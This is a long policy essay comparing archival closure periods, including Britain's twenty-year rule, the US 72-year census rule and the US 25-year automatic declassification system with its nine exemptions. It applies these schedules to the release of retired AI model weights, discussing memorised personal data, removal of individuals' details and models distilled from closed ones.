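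The Foreign Office had the most serious problem. It had assigned its reviewers to 20,000 files from former colonial governments, and it held another 600,000 files in what it called special collections. It planned to prepare 14,000 of its regular files a year. Over the ten-year transition, that would cover about 40% of the files from 1983 to 2002 that it expected to transfer, which implies a total of around 350,000, or 17,500 for each year of records. At that rate it could not clear even one year of records annually, and the transition required two. The Foreign Office proposed to start with the subjects historians asked for most, such as the Middle East. Allan accepted that this order was sensible but called the continuing delay unsatisfactory and asked ministers to consider more resources.

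Money alone would not have solved the problem quickly, because sensitivity review is slow, specialist work. Reviewers, many of them retired officials working part-time, read sensitive files page by page and consult other departments whose secrets might appear in them. Allan asked whether departments could pool their reviewers, but nobody he spoke to thought it workable, because reviewers need to know the business of the department whose files they read. He also pointed to a bias towards closure. Junior staff often make the decisions, and they have more to lose from releasing a damaging paper than from closing a harmless one.

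The magazine agendaNi counted 1,638 files from 1983 and 1984, of which 1,047 (64%) were fully open, 366 were partly open and 225 remained closed. It does not identify the archive, and the total is too small to represent the whole government.

Digital records make page-by-page review even harder. Officials used to keep papers in order in a single file, but emails and documents from the 1990s onwards are poorly labelled, scattered across several systems and too numerous to read. Allan describes one agency that ran an enormous keyword search and then had to remove thousands of irrelevant results by hand. He feared that departments would close large blocks of digital records to be safe. In 2010 the government promised an independent review of its digital records strategy from 2012, but Allan could find no evidence that anyone had carried it out.

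Copying and storing the files is now much easier than checking them. The National Archives' *Annual report and accounts 2025-26* (2026) describes the records of the Grenfell Tower fire inquiry, more than half a million items totalling 1,100 gigabytes, which the archive has finished publishing. The archive put the records of the inquiry into the death of Dawn Sturgess online the day they arrived. Inquiry records are easier to release quickly, though, because an inquiry gathers its documents for a public purpose from the start.

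The ten-year transition is over, but departments are still asking to keep files. The Advisory Council considered 1,132 retention applications in 2025–26. In May 2025, staff from the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office told the Council that the department risked failing to meet its legal duties on records. The chairman wrote to the department's most senior official, but the reply did not settle the Council's concerns. Members also suspected that the department and the Cabinet Office were treating similar diplomatic papers differently, with one retaining papers that the other would transfer as closed records.

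In December 2025 the Cabinet Office released more than 600 files under the twenty-year rule, The National Archives announced. Files from 2005 were due for release that year. Much older records are also still being transferred. The Ministry of Defence is due to finish handing over about 9.7 million service records by April 2027, having kept many of them for decades to manage pensions. So many people asked to see them that the team handling requests grew from three people in 2021 to 70 by March 2026. This transfer moved the work of checking from the department to the archive.

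### Choosing a number for weights

Model archives should not copy the British twenty-year period. It was based on the length of official careers, the judgement of people selecting paper files, and the cost of reviewing those files faster. None of these affects how long a model's weights stay dangerous or commercially valuable. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was in service for about sixteen months, so a twenty-year closure would last about fifteen times as long.

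The way the number was chosen does carry over to models. The government and its reviewers disagreed by five years, admitted that neither could prove its figure was right, and settled the matter politically, with exceptions for the groups that had objected most effectively. The people drafting a schedule for models will face similar pressure from companies, researchers and security officials. They are unlikely to find a figure that follows from the evidence, but they can record why they chose theirs. The 2010 response is still useful because it gave its reasons, and readers can check whether each one still holds.

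Shortening the closure period later will cost money. British ministers cut theirs from thirty years to twenty without giving departments extra funds, and the department with the most sensitive files fell furthest behind. For a model, the main expense is likely to be testing before release. If a company's safety staff must fund that testing from the same budget as their work on new models, the release of old models will be delayed. Setting money aside when the model is retired would help, as would a payment for each model reviewed, similar to the arrangement for local archives.

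A keeper that wants to shorten its closure period from five years to three could use the archives' method. If it reviewed one extra year's models annually, the change would take two years. Britain's backlog was bad because it began with millions of unread files, whereas an AI company has perhaps a few dozen retired models and could list them all within a month.

Someone also has to notice when a release is overdue. The National Archives published figures on overdue files every six months, and Allan used them to tell that departments were doing worse than they claimed. When xAI missed its date for Grok 3, users on Reddit had to point it out. A public list of archived models, with each one's due date and any extension, would cost almost nothing. Extensions should need a stated reason and an end date, and a backlog should not count as a reason.

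## Closing records to protect people: the 72-year census rule

Britain's twenty-year rule suits papers about government business, but records about private people can stay sensitive for their lifetimes and sometimes longer. A national census, the largest record of this kind, needs one closure period for everybody because no archivist can check which of 150 million people have died.

The US government counts the country's population every ten years, and the law penalises anyone who refuses to answer. The government keeps individual answers closed for 72 years, then publishes them with people's names. The 1950 returns, which opened on 1 April 2022, also give addresses, race, marital status, jobs and salaries, according to AP's *Census records from 1950 could solve some family mysteries* (2022).

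### How the number came about

The US National Archives was founded in 1934 and at first had to persuade other agencies to hand over their records. The Census Bureau refused. NPR's *The U.S. census's 72-year confidentiality rule has a strange history* (2022) quotes a 1934 memo in which the Bureau's director argued that the public would get little use from the returns unless he kept control of them.

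By 1942 the Bureau had changed its mind. It handed over the returns from 1790 to 1870, the newest of which were 72 years old, and the archive announced that private individuals could use them for research.

The release of later censuses was still unsettled. The Federal Records Act of 1950 limited most restrictions on agency records to fifty years, unless the Archivist of the United States decided that a record needed longer. Wayne Grover, then the Archivist, told Congress that census returns might need longer but would open eventually, according to the US National Archives' history of the rule.

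Two letters, published in the National Archives' *1952 Exchange of Correspondence* (1952), set the 72-year period. On 26 August 1952 Roy Peel, the Census Bureau's director, offered to transfer the returns to the archive once his staff no longer needed them for statistics. Seventy-two years after each census, the archive could disclose the contents for "legitimate historical, genealogical or other worth-while research", but it had to take precautions against anyone using them to harm the people they described.

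Grover accepted on 10 October. He would judge searchers by their reputation, their ties to a research institution and their relationship to the family concerned, and would consider how long ago any damaging information had come out. Under the 1952 agreement, then, a return opened after 72 years only to people the archive trusted, and these checks helped protect the people recorded in it.

In 1972, when the 1900 census came due for release, the Census Bureau argued that the 1952 agreement was invalid because it conflicted with the law protecting census answers, and that the returns should stay closed forever. The 1900 census was the first large one to come due since 1880, because a fire in 1921 had damaged or destroyed most of the 1890 returns. Attorney General Elliot Richardson decided in June 1973 that the archive could open the 1900 returns. Until 1977, the archive let only approved researchers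 see them, on its premises and with almost no copying.

Congress ended the dispute with *Public Law 95-416* (1978). The Act requires the archive to release census returns in line with the 1952 letters and any amendments to them, but it doesn't specify 72 years. The Census Bureau's director and the Archivist can therefore change the period themselves, provided they publish the amendment. The same Act cut the general limit on restrictions for other federal records from fifty years to thirty, but left the longer period for census returns unchanged.

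### A lifespan or an accident

The usual explanation for the 72-year rule, that 72 years is a lifespan, fits the figures poorly. Average life expectancy in the US was 68 when Peel wrote his letter and about 73 when Congress passed the Act. Jessie Kratz, the historian of the US National Archives, told NPR that she heard the explanation when she started work there.

James Rhoads, then Archivist, told Congress in 1973 that the National Archives' files contained no explanation for the 72-year period. In 1975 the acting Archivist, James O'Neill, testified that the opening of the 1870 census in 1942 had set the precedent. Kratz thinks that is the most likely origin but has found no document that confirms it. David McMillen, who worked for both the Census Bureau and the National Archives, considers the question open.

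The timing is another reason to suspect that the 72-year figure was an accident. The 1880 census turned 72 in 1952, so Peel's number allowed the archive to open the next census in line immediately, and it did so that year. A reader who says they were once an archivist suggests a practical motive in a comment on the National Archives history. According to the comment, the Census Bureau wanted to get rid of paper returns it could not afford to microfilm, and the archive would take them only if the public could eventually use them. The comment cites no documents, but most of the terms in Peel's letter do concern microfilm, storage and copying charges.

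Official pages disagree about the date of the agreement. *The 1950 Census Records Release*, a U.S. Census Bureau fact sheet, dates it to 1942 and describes 72 years as a balance between public access and confidentiality. Another Bureau page, *The 72-Year Rule*, refers readers to the archive's history, which gives 1952. Both letters are dated 1952, so the later date is correct. The Bureau seems to have confused the agreement with the transfer ten years earlier. It probably also came up with the explanation about balance in hindsight. Peel mentioned the rights of individuals, but neither man explained why 72 years would protect those rights better than 60 or 90.

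### Who is still alive when the records open

Most babies counted in the April 1950 census were still alive when the returns opened 72 years later. Bell and Miller (2005), in *Life Tables for the United States Social Security Area 1900-2100*, estimated how many of every 100,000 people born in a given year would reach each age. The table below applies their figures for Americans born in 1950 to the closure periods that several countries use for census returns.

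| Closure period | Where it applies | Men still alive | Women still alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 years | United States | 65% | 76% |
| 92 years | Canada | 11% | 22% |
| 99 years | Australia | 1.7% | 4.6% |
| 100 years | Britain and Ireland | 1.2% | 3.4% |

These are American death rates, partly projected in 2005, so they only approximate rates elsewhere. They also count from birth, which slightly understates the chance of survival for a baby already alive on census day.

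The 72-year rule protects adults well, since someone who was 30 in 1950 would have been 102 when the records opened in 2022, but it does little for children. About 47 million of the 151 million people in the 1950 census, or 31%, were under 18. Bell and Miller's figures suggest that about half of those born in 1940 would live to 80. On that basis, the archive published the childhood details of roughly 20 million living people.

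Elaine Powell, a genealogist born in 1946, told AP that she set an alarm for the release of the 1950 census and found her own entry just after midnight. She was delighted, and a child's entry in 1950 disclosed little beyond a name, an age and a household. But a return can also contain facts that a family chose not to tell. Powell was also looking for a great-grandmother with dementia whom her family had kept hidden at home.

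The 1960 returns will open in April 2032. The US National Archives began digitising them within months of releasing the 1950 returns because there is much more to digitise. The 1960 census fills about 41,000 rolls of microfilm, compared with 6,373 for 1950 (Tudico 2022, *National Archives Begins Work on 1960 Census Records Release*). Bell and Miller expect 68% of men and 78% of women born in 1960 to be alive at 72, slightly more than for those born in 1950.

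NPR notes that a rule based on lifespan would now set the period at 77 years, the average life expectancy in 2022. That would not help much, because by Bell and Miller's figures 54% of men and 67% of women born in 1950 will reach 77. Roughly half of all newborns outlive the average lifespan, so a rule meant to protect nearly everyone has to last about 100 years, the lifespan British archivists already assume for personal files.

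Even a century leaves a few survivors. Ireland opened its 1926 census in April 2026, and its National Archives found 48 people from that census to act as "centenarian ambassadors". One of them, 103-year-old Joe Davis, was pleased to read about himself, as The Irish Times' *What is it like to live through a century?* (2026) reports. For England and Wales, living people over 100 can ask the genealogy company Findmypast to take down their entries in the 1921 census, according to Findmypast's *What about people in the 1921 Census who are still alive?*

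The harm may also outlast the person. The 1926 Irish census returns for the mother and baby home in Tuam, an institution for unmarried mothers, list 120 children aged between eight months and six years. They have the word "illegitimate" where other forms recorded whether a child's parents were living. The returns for one asylum name all 1,735 residents, while those for another give only initials, which protected its residents better than a hundred years of closure did. The Irish Times' *Names of children in mother and baby homes among records released* (2026) describes these returns.

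### Canada's argument over consent

Canada has argued more openly than the United States about whether people should have a say in the release of their census records. Its archive opened the 1891 and 1901 returns after 92 years. In 1998 the government held back the 1906 returns because its lawyers advised that the law had guaranteed secrecy to people who answered censuses after 1901. *Bill S-18* (Robertson and Dolin, 2004), a briefing for Canada's parliament, describes the dispute that followed.

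An expert panel concluded that nobody had intended the guarantee to last forever and that 92 years was long enough. The Privacy Commissioner, Bruce Phillips, disagreed, arguing that the government needed each person's consent before using information for anything other than its original purpose.

As a compromise, the Government of Canada's *Statistics Act* (2005) would open censuses taken from 1910 to 2005 after 92 years, but from later censuses it would release only the records of people who had agreed at the time. Australia was already asking households whether they agreed to release after 99 years.

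Robertson and Dolin noticed that the person who fills in the form may be answering for a whole household, which complicates consent. Requiring consent also leaves gaps in the record. In 2017 Canada dropped the requirement for future censuses. The Government of Canada's *Statistics Act* (2017) keeps it only for the censuses of 2006, 2011 and 2016 and a household survey from 2011. Historians will therefore get a partial census in 2098 and a complete one, for 2021, in 2113.

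### What the rule promises, and what breaking it would cost

The Census Bureau now presents the 72-year closure as part of the promise of confidentiality it uses to persuade households to answer. But people who answered in April 1950 were never promised 72 years, because Peel did not propose the number until August 1952, and officials applied it to them afterwards. People counted from 1980 onwards answered after Congress had made the agreement law, so they have a better claim to the full 72 years.

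Some genealogists want a fifty-year rule, which would open the 1980 returns in 2030, when most of the people in them will still be alive. Opening the returns early would break the terms on which those people answered, whereas a longer period for future censuses would make historians wait but break no promise to respondents. A drafter who is unsure should therefore start with the longer period and shorten it only for material that people have yet to supply.

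It is harder to estimate how much an early release would reduce trust. Canadians told the polling firm Environics that opening old returns would affect their cooperation with future censuses, but what they expected to do may differ from what they would have done. In a Canadian health survey, fewer than 5% of respondents refused to let officials share their answers with local health authorities. The expert panel took the risk seriously enough to ask the government to tell people plainly that confidentiality would end after 92 years.

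Governments can also break the promise without releasing records to the public, because a closure period does not protect people from the body that holds the records. During the Second World War, the US lifted privacy protections and used census records to identify people of Japanese descent in the Washington area.

### How name search changed what opening means

When Peel and Grover made their agreement, opening a census meant letting a trusted searcher look through film. The records were arranged by district, so without an index the searcher needed to know roughly where a person had lived. This difficulty protected people from casual searches.

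When the 1950 census opened, the National Archives offered a name search on the first day of a release for the first time, according to Macchi (2022) in *A Decade of Work Culminates in 1950 Census Release on April 1*. Software had read the handwritten names, and officials described the result as a first draft that was most reliable for heads of households. Volunteers then corrected it, reviewing more than half of the 151 million names within about two months, according to Deseret News.

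The archive also planned to let anyone download the whole collection of more than 165 terabytes. In *1950 Census Release Will Offer Enhanced Digital Access, Public Collaboration Opportunity*, Macchi (2021) notes that companies could then publish the data on their own sites.

The 1950 census, opened in 2022, had the same closure period as the 1940 census but exposed people much more. A 72-year-old whose entry was on an unindexed reel in 1973 was hard to find, while one in 2022 could be found in seconds. An opening schedule should therefore state the form in which an item will open as well as the date, and somebody should check shortly before the opening whether new tools have made that form more revealing than the drafters expected.

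### Personal details inside a model

Companies train language models on text that contains a great deal about private people. It can include news stories, court reports, forum posts, staff directories and sometimes users' conversations with a chatbot. A model has memorised a passage if it can reproduce the passage word for word, or nearly so, from its weights alone. Researchers test for this by giving a model the opening words of a passage from its training text and checking whether it continues correctly.

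Measurements from 2025 and 2026 broadly agree that models can closely reproduce a small part of their training text but not most of it, because the text is far larger than the weights. Larger models tend to reproduce a larger share, and passages that appeared more often in training are more likely to be reproduced. Researchers have recovered long stretches of well-known books from downloadable models.

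Few private addresses appear online as often as a famous novel, so the risk to most people is low. It is higher for someone whose details many websites have copied, such as the victim of a widely reported crime. The measurements tend to understate the problem because testers find only what they look for. A chatbot that refuses to give out an address may still have it in its weights, and anyone with the weights can try to train the refusal away.

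Better downloadable models reduce the fear that an archived model will be misused, but they don't make it safer to reveal personal information. An archived model that reveals the address of a woman hiding from a violent former husband endangers her for as long as she needs to hide, even if newer models don't know the address.

An archived model may reveal little about private people that a search engine or an already downloadable model would not, provided the text it was trained on is still online, because companies train on much of the same public web. This reasoning does not hold for pages that people have since deleted, and least of all for private conversations that were never public.

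### Why one person's details are hard to remove

An archive can black out one line of a census return, and Findmypast can take down one entry, but a model's weight file has no separate entry for each person. Someone's details may have come from dozens of pages, some of which used a nickname or gave no name. To remove those details, the company would have to find all the pages, and it may not have kept its training text.

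Further training can stop a model from answering questions about a named person, but it may also block answers about everyone else with the same name, and a reader may still work out the answer from other facts. As with dangerous knowledge, this training may only suppress the information without removing it. Retraining from scratch without the relevant pages would be far more reliable, but it would cost about as much as the original training. If thousands of people asked for removal at different times, the company would face that choice repeatedly.

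A company that hosts a model itself can at least filter its answers, but once it publishes the weights, anyone who runs a copy can leave the filter out.

### Choosing a period for weights

A lifespan rule would be simple to apply to models but would close almost all of them for most of a century. A model trained in 2024 could contain the name of a baby born that year. The model would open in 2096 under the American rule and in 2124 under the British one. By then, few people would be able to run it, and most of the researchers who want it now would be dead.

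It makes more sense to treat personal data as a ground for exemption than to build it into the default closure period. A company seeking an exemption would have to show what it tested and what it found. It could plant invented personal records in the training text and later check whether the model repeats them, which would measure memorisation without exposing anyone real. It could also search for the details of people who have asked for protection. A model that reveals little personal data beyond what is already public could open on the normal schedule.

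Models trained on users' conversations deserve stricter treatment. Testing for every private fact in millions of chats is impractical, and one serious leak could greatly harm the person concerned. Unless the company can show that it removed identifying details before training, the models' weights should stay closed for about a human lifetime.

Phillips's objection applies here too. Someone who let a company train on a conversation agreed to help improve a product, not to let strangers one day download the resulting model. A company that may want to release its weights can say so in its terms before it collects the data, state the closure period, and let users refuse. Even then, a user cannot consent for the relatives, patients or colleagues who appear in the conversation, just as one member of a household could not properly answer for the others on a census form.

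## Automatic declassification at 25 years and its exemptions

Some government secrets stay sensitive longer than others, but the United States sets the same 25-year deadline for declassifying nearly all the classified records it considers worth keeping. An agency that wants more time for particular information must ask in advance and give its reasons.

President Barack Obama set the current rules in *Executive Order 13526* (2009). An executive order is a president's written instruction to the federal government, and a later president can replace it without Congress's approval. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), part of the US National Archives, supervises how agencies apply Obama's order.

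### From classification to the 25-year deadline

An official who classifies information must set a date or event for its declassification. The date can be up to 25 years away, and if the official names none, the limit is ten years (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Officials have not always honoured such dates. A 1963 study of radio needs for US forces in the Pacific was due for declassification in 1975, but nobody declassified it. In *Two Steps Forward, One Step Back*, James David (2007) notes that it would have stayed secret indefinitely without a later general deadline.

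Under the general deadline in section 3.3 of the order, a record loses its classified status on 31 December of the year it turns 25, whether or not anyone has reviewed it. If nobody can tell when the record was written, the 25 years run from the date it was classified.

The deadline covers only records that the National Archives has approved for permanent preservation. *Can We Finally See Those Records?* (David, 2013) estimates that they make up about 8% of all classified records. Most other records stay classified until the agency is due to destroy them, so the public never sees them.

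Some records get extra time:

- **Files.** Papers kept together as a block stay closed until the newest of them is 25 years old. David found a Defense Department collection on military rights abroad that ran from 1944 to 1991. Its oldest papers would be 72 before the deadline reached them.
- **Film, tape and similar media.** An agency can take up to five more years if the format makes review harder or more expensive.
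- **Forgotten records.** An agency that finds records it accidentally failed to review has up to three years from the discovery.

Many records also contain secrets that belong to more than one agency. An Army report might quote a CIA estimate, which the Army has no authority to declassify. The Army's reviewers therefore mark the record for the CIA to examine, a step known as a referral. The order created a National Declassification Center at the National Archives to send out these referrals and prioritize them, taking into account researchers' interest and how likely the records are to be declassified.

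An agency has one year to answer a referral from the Center, or three years if the referral comes from a review facility run by another agency. If it misses the deadline, its information in that record is automatically declassified, so an agency that wants to keep the information secret has to respond in time.

### The nine exemptions

The head of an agency can exempt specific information from the 25-year deadline if releasing it would "clearly and demonstrably" be expected to do one of nine things:

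1. Identify a confidential human source, expose a relationship with a foreign intelligence service, or weaken an intelligence method that is in use, available or under development.
2. Help somebody develop, produce or use weapons of mass destruction.
3. Weaken American codes or codebreaking.
4. Weaken the use of state-of-the-art technology in an American weapon.
5. Reveal war plans that are still in effect, or parts of old plans that current ones reuse.
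6. Seriously harm relations with a foreign government or diplomacy that is still under way.
7. Make it harder to protect the president and other people under official protection.
8. Seriously weaken current emergency plans, or reveal current weak points in installations or infrastructure.
9. Break a law or treaty that does not allow opening at 25 years.

Nuclear weapons design information is mostly outside this system, because a separate statute governs it.

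Six of the nine exemptions depend at least partly on present conditions. A war plan, for example, must still be in effect, and a vulnerability must still exist. The reviewer has to judge what harm the information could do now, and a document's age doesn't determine whether it is exempt.

The order also forbids keeping information classified to hide a crime or an administrative error, to avoid embarrassing a person or agency, or to restrain competition. An agency must consider a record's contents and cannot exempt it merely because of its document type.

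### How an agency gets an exemption

The Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) decides whether an exemption stands. The departments of Justice, Defense and State, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the National Archives and the National Security Advisor each appoint one senior member. The CIA can add a voting member when the panel discusses CIA information.

An agency must apply for an exemption at least a year before the deadline. It describes the information, explains why it must stay secret, and names a date or verifiable event that will end the secrecy. Agencies usually do this in a declassification guide, a manual reviewers use to identify subjects to withhold. The National Archives' *Exemptions from Automatic Declassification* explains that a guide must define each subject narrowly and connect it to one of the nine exemptions. ISCAP's staff negotiate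 changes with the agency before the members vote. Without the panel's approval, the exemption has no effect and the records lose their classified status.

The panel can refuse an exemption or order an earlier opening date. An agency head who disagrees can appeal to the president, and the information stays classified in the meantime. This is a stronger check than the British one, where the Advisory Council advises and a minister or department decides. But most of the panel's members come from bodies that produce or use secrets. They should catch an agency that asks for far more than its peers, but may be less alert to habits that all the agencies share.

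An agency can also ask to delay opening a whole series of files if the contents "almost invariably" qualify for exemption. It must explain how it reached that conclusion and, in most cases, give an opening date no later than the fiftieth year.

An exempted record gets a new deadline on 31 December of its fiftieth year. Two kinds of information can stay classified past that date without further approval: the identities of human sources, and key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. An agency can keep anything else classified only "in extraordinary cases" and with the panel's agreement. The next deadline, at 75 years, applies even to the identities of human sources. To keep a record classified beyond it, an agency must apply again in the five years before the deadline. The White House's *21st Century Government* describes this as the first time that US rules barred indefinite classification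 and set enforceable deadlines for exempted records.

### One document from June 2001

Suppose an American diplomat sent a classified cable in June 2001. The cable reports a trade meeting, quotes a foreign minister's private criticism of a neighbouring country, and names an informant in the minister's office. The State Department will preserve it permanently.

| Date | What happens to the cable |
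|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | Last day to propose an exemption that the panel has not already approved |
| 31 December 2026 | Loses classified status unless it contains exempt information |
| End of 2046 to end of 2050 | The State Department can propose further exemptions at 50 years |
| 31 December 2051 | Loses classified status, except for the informant's name and anything exempt at 50 years |
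| End of 2071 to end of 2075 | The State Department can propose an exemption at 75 years |
| 31 December 2076 | Everything left loses classified status unless the panel has approved a further exemption |

If the cable contained only the report of the meeting, it would be declassified at the end of 2026. The State Department already has approval to withhold information that would seriously harm foreign relations and information that identifies sources, so a reviewer can withhold this cable, and probably all of it would stay closed. David found that every agency except the CIA reviewed records on a pass-fail basis, in which one sensitive word keeps the whole document closed. To get the harmless paragraphs, a reader would have to request a separate review, which obliges the agency to black out the secrets and release the rest.

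The minister's remarks could stay closed in 2051 if the State Department still had its current 50-year exemption for foreign relations. It has no 75-year exemption, so the remarks would open at the end of 2076 unless it obtained one. The informant's name would come up for decision on the same day. An informant who was 30 in 2001 would be 105 by then, and the main reasons for secrecy would be to protect relatives or to keep future informants willing to trust the government.

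If the diplomat's office kept the cable in a file that ran until 2004, all these deadlines would be later, and the first would fall at the end of 2029.

The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) warns that records about the attacks of 11 September 2001 are close to their 25-year deadline. The board, which Congress created to advise on secrecy, wants the government to give priority to two sets of papers from the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry. One is a 7,000-word summary of intelligence given to presidents in the three years before the attacks. The other consists of seventeen interview transcripts, including those of the president and vice president. The Commission wanted these papers opened, but they remained classified for more than two decades.

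### Who holds exemptions in 2026

The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) publishes a list of approved exemptions, which reviewers use to decide where to send referrals. The latest, *ISOO Notice 2026-04* (3 August 2026), lists 32 bodies, counting military commands and parts of departments separately. All 32 can exempt some information at 25 years, and 28 have at least one exemption at 50 years, not counting the special provisions for human sources and weapons design.

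Only six have exemptions at 75 years:

| Body | What it can withhold at 75 years |
|---|---|
| Central Intelligence Agency | Intelligence sources and methods; weapons of mass destruction; foreign relations |
| National Security Agency | Intelligence sources and methods; codes; foreign relations; protection of officials; information closed by law or treaty |
| Office of the Secretary of Defense | Intelligence sources and methods; weapons of mass destruction; war plans; foreign relations; information closed by law or treaty |
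| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Emergency plans and weak points |
| Secret Service | Protection of officials |
| US Mint | Emergency plans and weak points |

The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs spy satellites, has all nine exemptions at 25 and 50 years but none at 75. The Federal Emergency Management Agency has one, for emergency plans and weak points. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence is the newest agency on the list. It turned 20 in 2025, and the panel approved its first guide in May 2026, in time for its oldest records.

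An agency that is not on the list of approved exemptions cannot keep its information classified beyond 25 years. The Department of Commerce, for example, has classification guides but no approved exemption. Other agencies are not allowed to refer records to it, so its information in their files is declassified at 25 years without the department being consulted.

The number of bodies with 50-year exemptions has attracted criticism. In 2014 Steven Aftergood, who wrote about government secrecy for the Federation of American Scientists, noticed that all the major security agencies had one, although the order reserves them for extraordinary cases. The Federation's *New Exemptions from 50 Year Declassification Approved* remarks that such exemptions seemed to have become quite ordinary.

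In the same article, John Fitzpatrick, then ISOO's director, replied that the panel had approved no blanket exemptions, had made some agencies narrow their requests considerably, and had rejected others. The Mint's 75-year exemption, which sounded absurd, covered only the security specifications of the gold depository at Fort Knox, built in the late 1930s.

Fitzpatrick's answer addresses the Mint but is less conclusive about the larger agencies. A list of exemptions doesn't show whether each one covers fifty pages or fifty million, and the panel's discussions are confidential, so outsiders can't check how hard it presses agencies. The criticism is right that it has become normal for agencies to hold 50-year exemptions, but nobody outside the government can say whether it has become normal for records to be withheld under them.

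Another weakness is that many declassification guides are old. Agencies must review them at least every five years, according to the National Archives. Of the 31 guides in the August notice, 23 were approved more than five years ago, including those of the CIA, the Navy and the State Department. Some agencies may have reviewed their guides and found nothing to change. Even so, reviewers are using subject lists from 2018 and 2019 to judge what is still dangerous to release in 2026.

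An agency can sometimes apply the longer period when it first creates a record. The Information Security Oversight Office's *ISOO Notice 2025-01* (2025) explains that an agency may copy an approved exemption into the guide its staff use to classify new information, if the panel agrees and the information is still in active use. A record written in 2026 could then carry a date as late as 2076. This avoids repeated reviews of subjects that will obviously stay sensitive, such as the design of a safe, but nobody has to check at 25 years whether the original judgment was right.

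### What the deadlines achieved

The 25-year rule began with an order that President Bill Clinton signed in April 1995. Earlier presidents had tried weaker versions. Jimmy Carter's 1978 order required agencies to review their permanent records at twenty years, and they declassified more than 100 million pages from 1980 to 1982. In 1982, Ronald Reagan dropped the requirement for every agency except the National Archives. According to David, the government declassified fewer than 100 million pages under Reagan's order, which lasted until 1995. Officials were evidently much more willing to open files when they had to review them.

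Clinton's order gave agencies five years to deal with everything written before 1975, which ISOO estimated at more than 1.5 billion pages. The deadline then moved repeatedly:

| Order | New deadline for the old records |
|---|---|
| Clinton, 1995 | April 2000 |
| Clinton, 1999 | October 2001, or April 2003 if several agencies had an interest or the record concerned intelligence sources or methods |
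| Bush, 2003 | End of 2006, with three more years for records involving several agencies and five more for film and tape |
| Obama, 2009 | No common end date for referrals, but an agency loses its claim if it does not answer in time |

Clinton had expected agencies to sample low-risk files and open them in bulk, but almost all agencies read every line. Many also started late, and some seem to have counted on an extension.

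The 2006 deadline worked better. The Information Security Oversight Office (2005) estimated that 155 million pages still awaited review, and agencies had reviewed 44 million in the previous year. At that pace they would have needed three and a half years, but they had little more than two. Yet David concluded that every agency except the FBI had apparently reviewed its paper records in time, although reviewers had referred many of them to other agencies or exempted them. After two extensions, agencies seem to have believed that this deadline would not be extended again.

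In October 1995 the FBI obtained a permanent exemption from automatic declassification for all its records, on the ground that releasing them would violate privacy law. When its staff later examined the older files, they found that they didn't need a blanket exemption. On 31 December 2006, 270 million pages of FBI records were automatically declassified without review. David knew of no other records declassified this way. The public still could not read them, because someone had to check them for private information first.

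Declassified records can take years to become available. Archivists must remove papers that are still secret, check for personal details, describe what remains and move it to an open storeroom. David reported that 450 million declassified pages were waiting at the National Archives' main building in College Park, Maryland. The National Declassification Center later put the backlog there at 361 million pages. By the end of 2012, the center had fully processed almost 94 million of those pages and released 57 million, about 61% of those processed.

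The records that researchers wanted most were slow to appear. Most of what became available came from lower levels of government, some of it dating from the Second World War. David found that the top secret files of defence secretaries from the late 1950s to the early 1970s were still mostly unavailable. Some agencies also kept their records long after the 25-year deadline, as their schedules allowed. The CIA and the National Security Agency could wait fifty years before transferring anything to the National Archives, although the CIA put some declassified pages on a database there.

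Results varied a great deal between agencies:

| Agency, 1995–2011 | Pages reviewed | Pages declassified | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Department | 102 million | 86 million | 84% |
| Army | 295 million | 188 million | 64% |
| Navy | 592 million | 371 million | 63% |
| Air Force | 108 million | 44 million | 41% |
| CIA | 170 million | 37 million | 22% |
| Department of Energy | 15 million | 1 million | 7% |

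David doubts that these numbers are exact, because several agencies may have counted the same page and some probably included pages that were never secret. The large differences are still informative, since counting errors are unlikely to explain a gap between 84% and 7%. The subject of the records explains part of the gap, especially at the Department of Energy, whose files are full of nuclear information.

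ISOO's later totals suggest that agencies reviewed pages faster but did not declassify a larger share of them. In fiscal 2014 they reviewed 64.6 million pages and declassified 27.8 million, or 43% (infoDOCKET, *NARA's Information Security Oversight Office Releases Annual Report to the President FY2014*, 2015). The share was 42% in fiscal 2015, based on figures in infoDOCKET's *Access to Information* (2016). In fiscal 2016 they reviewed 102.2 million pages and declassified 43.9 million, again 43% (infoDOCKET, *National Archives Information Security Oversight Office Releases Annual Report to the President*, 2017).

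Newer figures are harder to find. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) has sections on spending and on declassification staff, but none on how many pages those staff reviewed or opened. Without that number, people outside the government cannot tell whether agencies are meeting the 25-year deadline.

### Documents made from other documents

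Most classification decisions apply to new documents that repeat or summarise facts already classified. In fiscal 2016, officials made 55.2 million decisions of this kind and 39,240 to classify a fact for the first time, a ratio of about 1,400 to one.

The order gives such a document the opening date of whichever source stays closed longest. If an analyst wrote a report in 2010 from two papers, due to open at the end of 2026 and the end of 2029, the report would carry the 2029 date, not a new one 25 years after 2010. It would also list its sources. The analyst should put the secret part in a separate annex if practical, so that the rest can circulate.

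The nearest equivalent for AI is distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another, usually to make a small, cheap model that behaves like a large one. Under the document rule, a model distilled from a closed one would stay closed at least until the original opened. If it was distilled from several closed models, it would take the latest of their opening dates.

Without such a rule, a company could keep a model closed as too dangerous while publishing a smaller copy that had learned many of the same skills. The requirement to list sources would also be useful, because an outsider cannot reliably tell from a weight file which models were used to train it.

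But the rule would often close too much. Nobody can read a distilled model to see what it took from the larger model, the way a reader can see which sentences an analyst took from a secret report. How much it learned depends on the questions its makers asked that model. A small model trained only on a large model's answers to arithmetic problems probably picked up nothing about pathogens, so closing it for years because of where its training data came from would protect no one.

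There is also no clear point at which a model stops counting as derived from another. Companies train on the web, which is full of chatbot answers, so a strict rule would treat almost every new model as derived from closed ones. Outsiders can distil a model by sending it questions through its public service, and they will not mark the result with an opening date. The company can forbid this in its terms, as xAI did for Grok 2.5, but may never find out that it happened.

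A drafter could keep the rule as a presumption that applies when a company deliberately trained a smaller model on large numbers of answers from a closed one. The company could overcome the presumption by testing the smaller model separately. Fine-tuned versions should inherit the original model's date without exception, because they keep nearly all of its knowledge.

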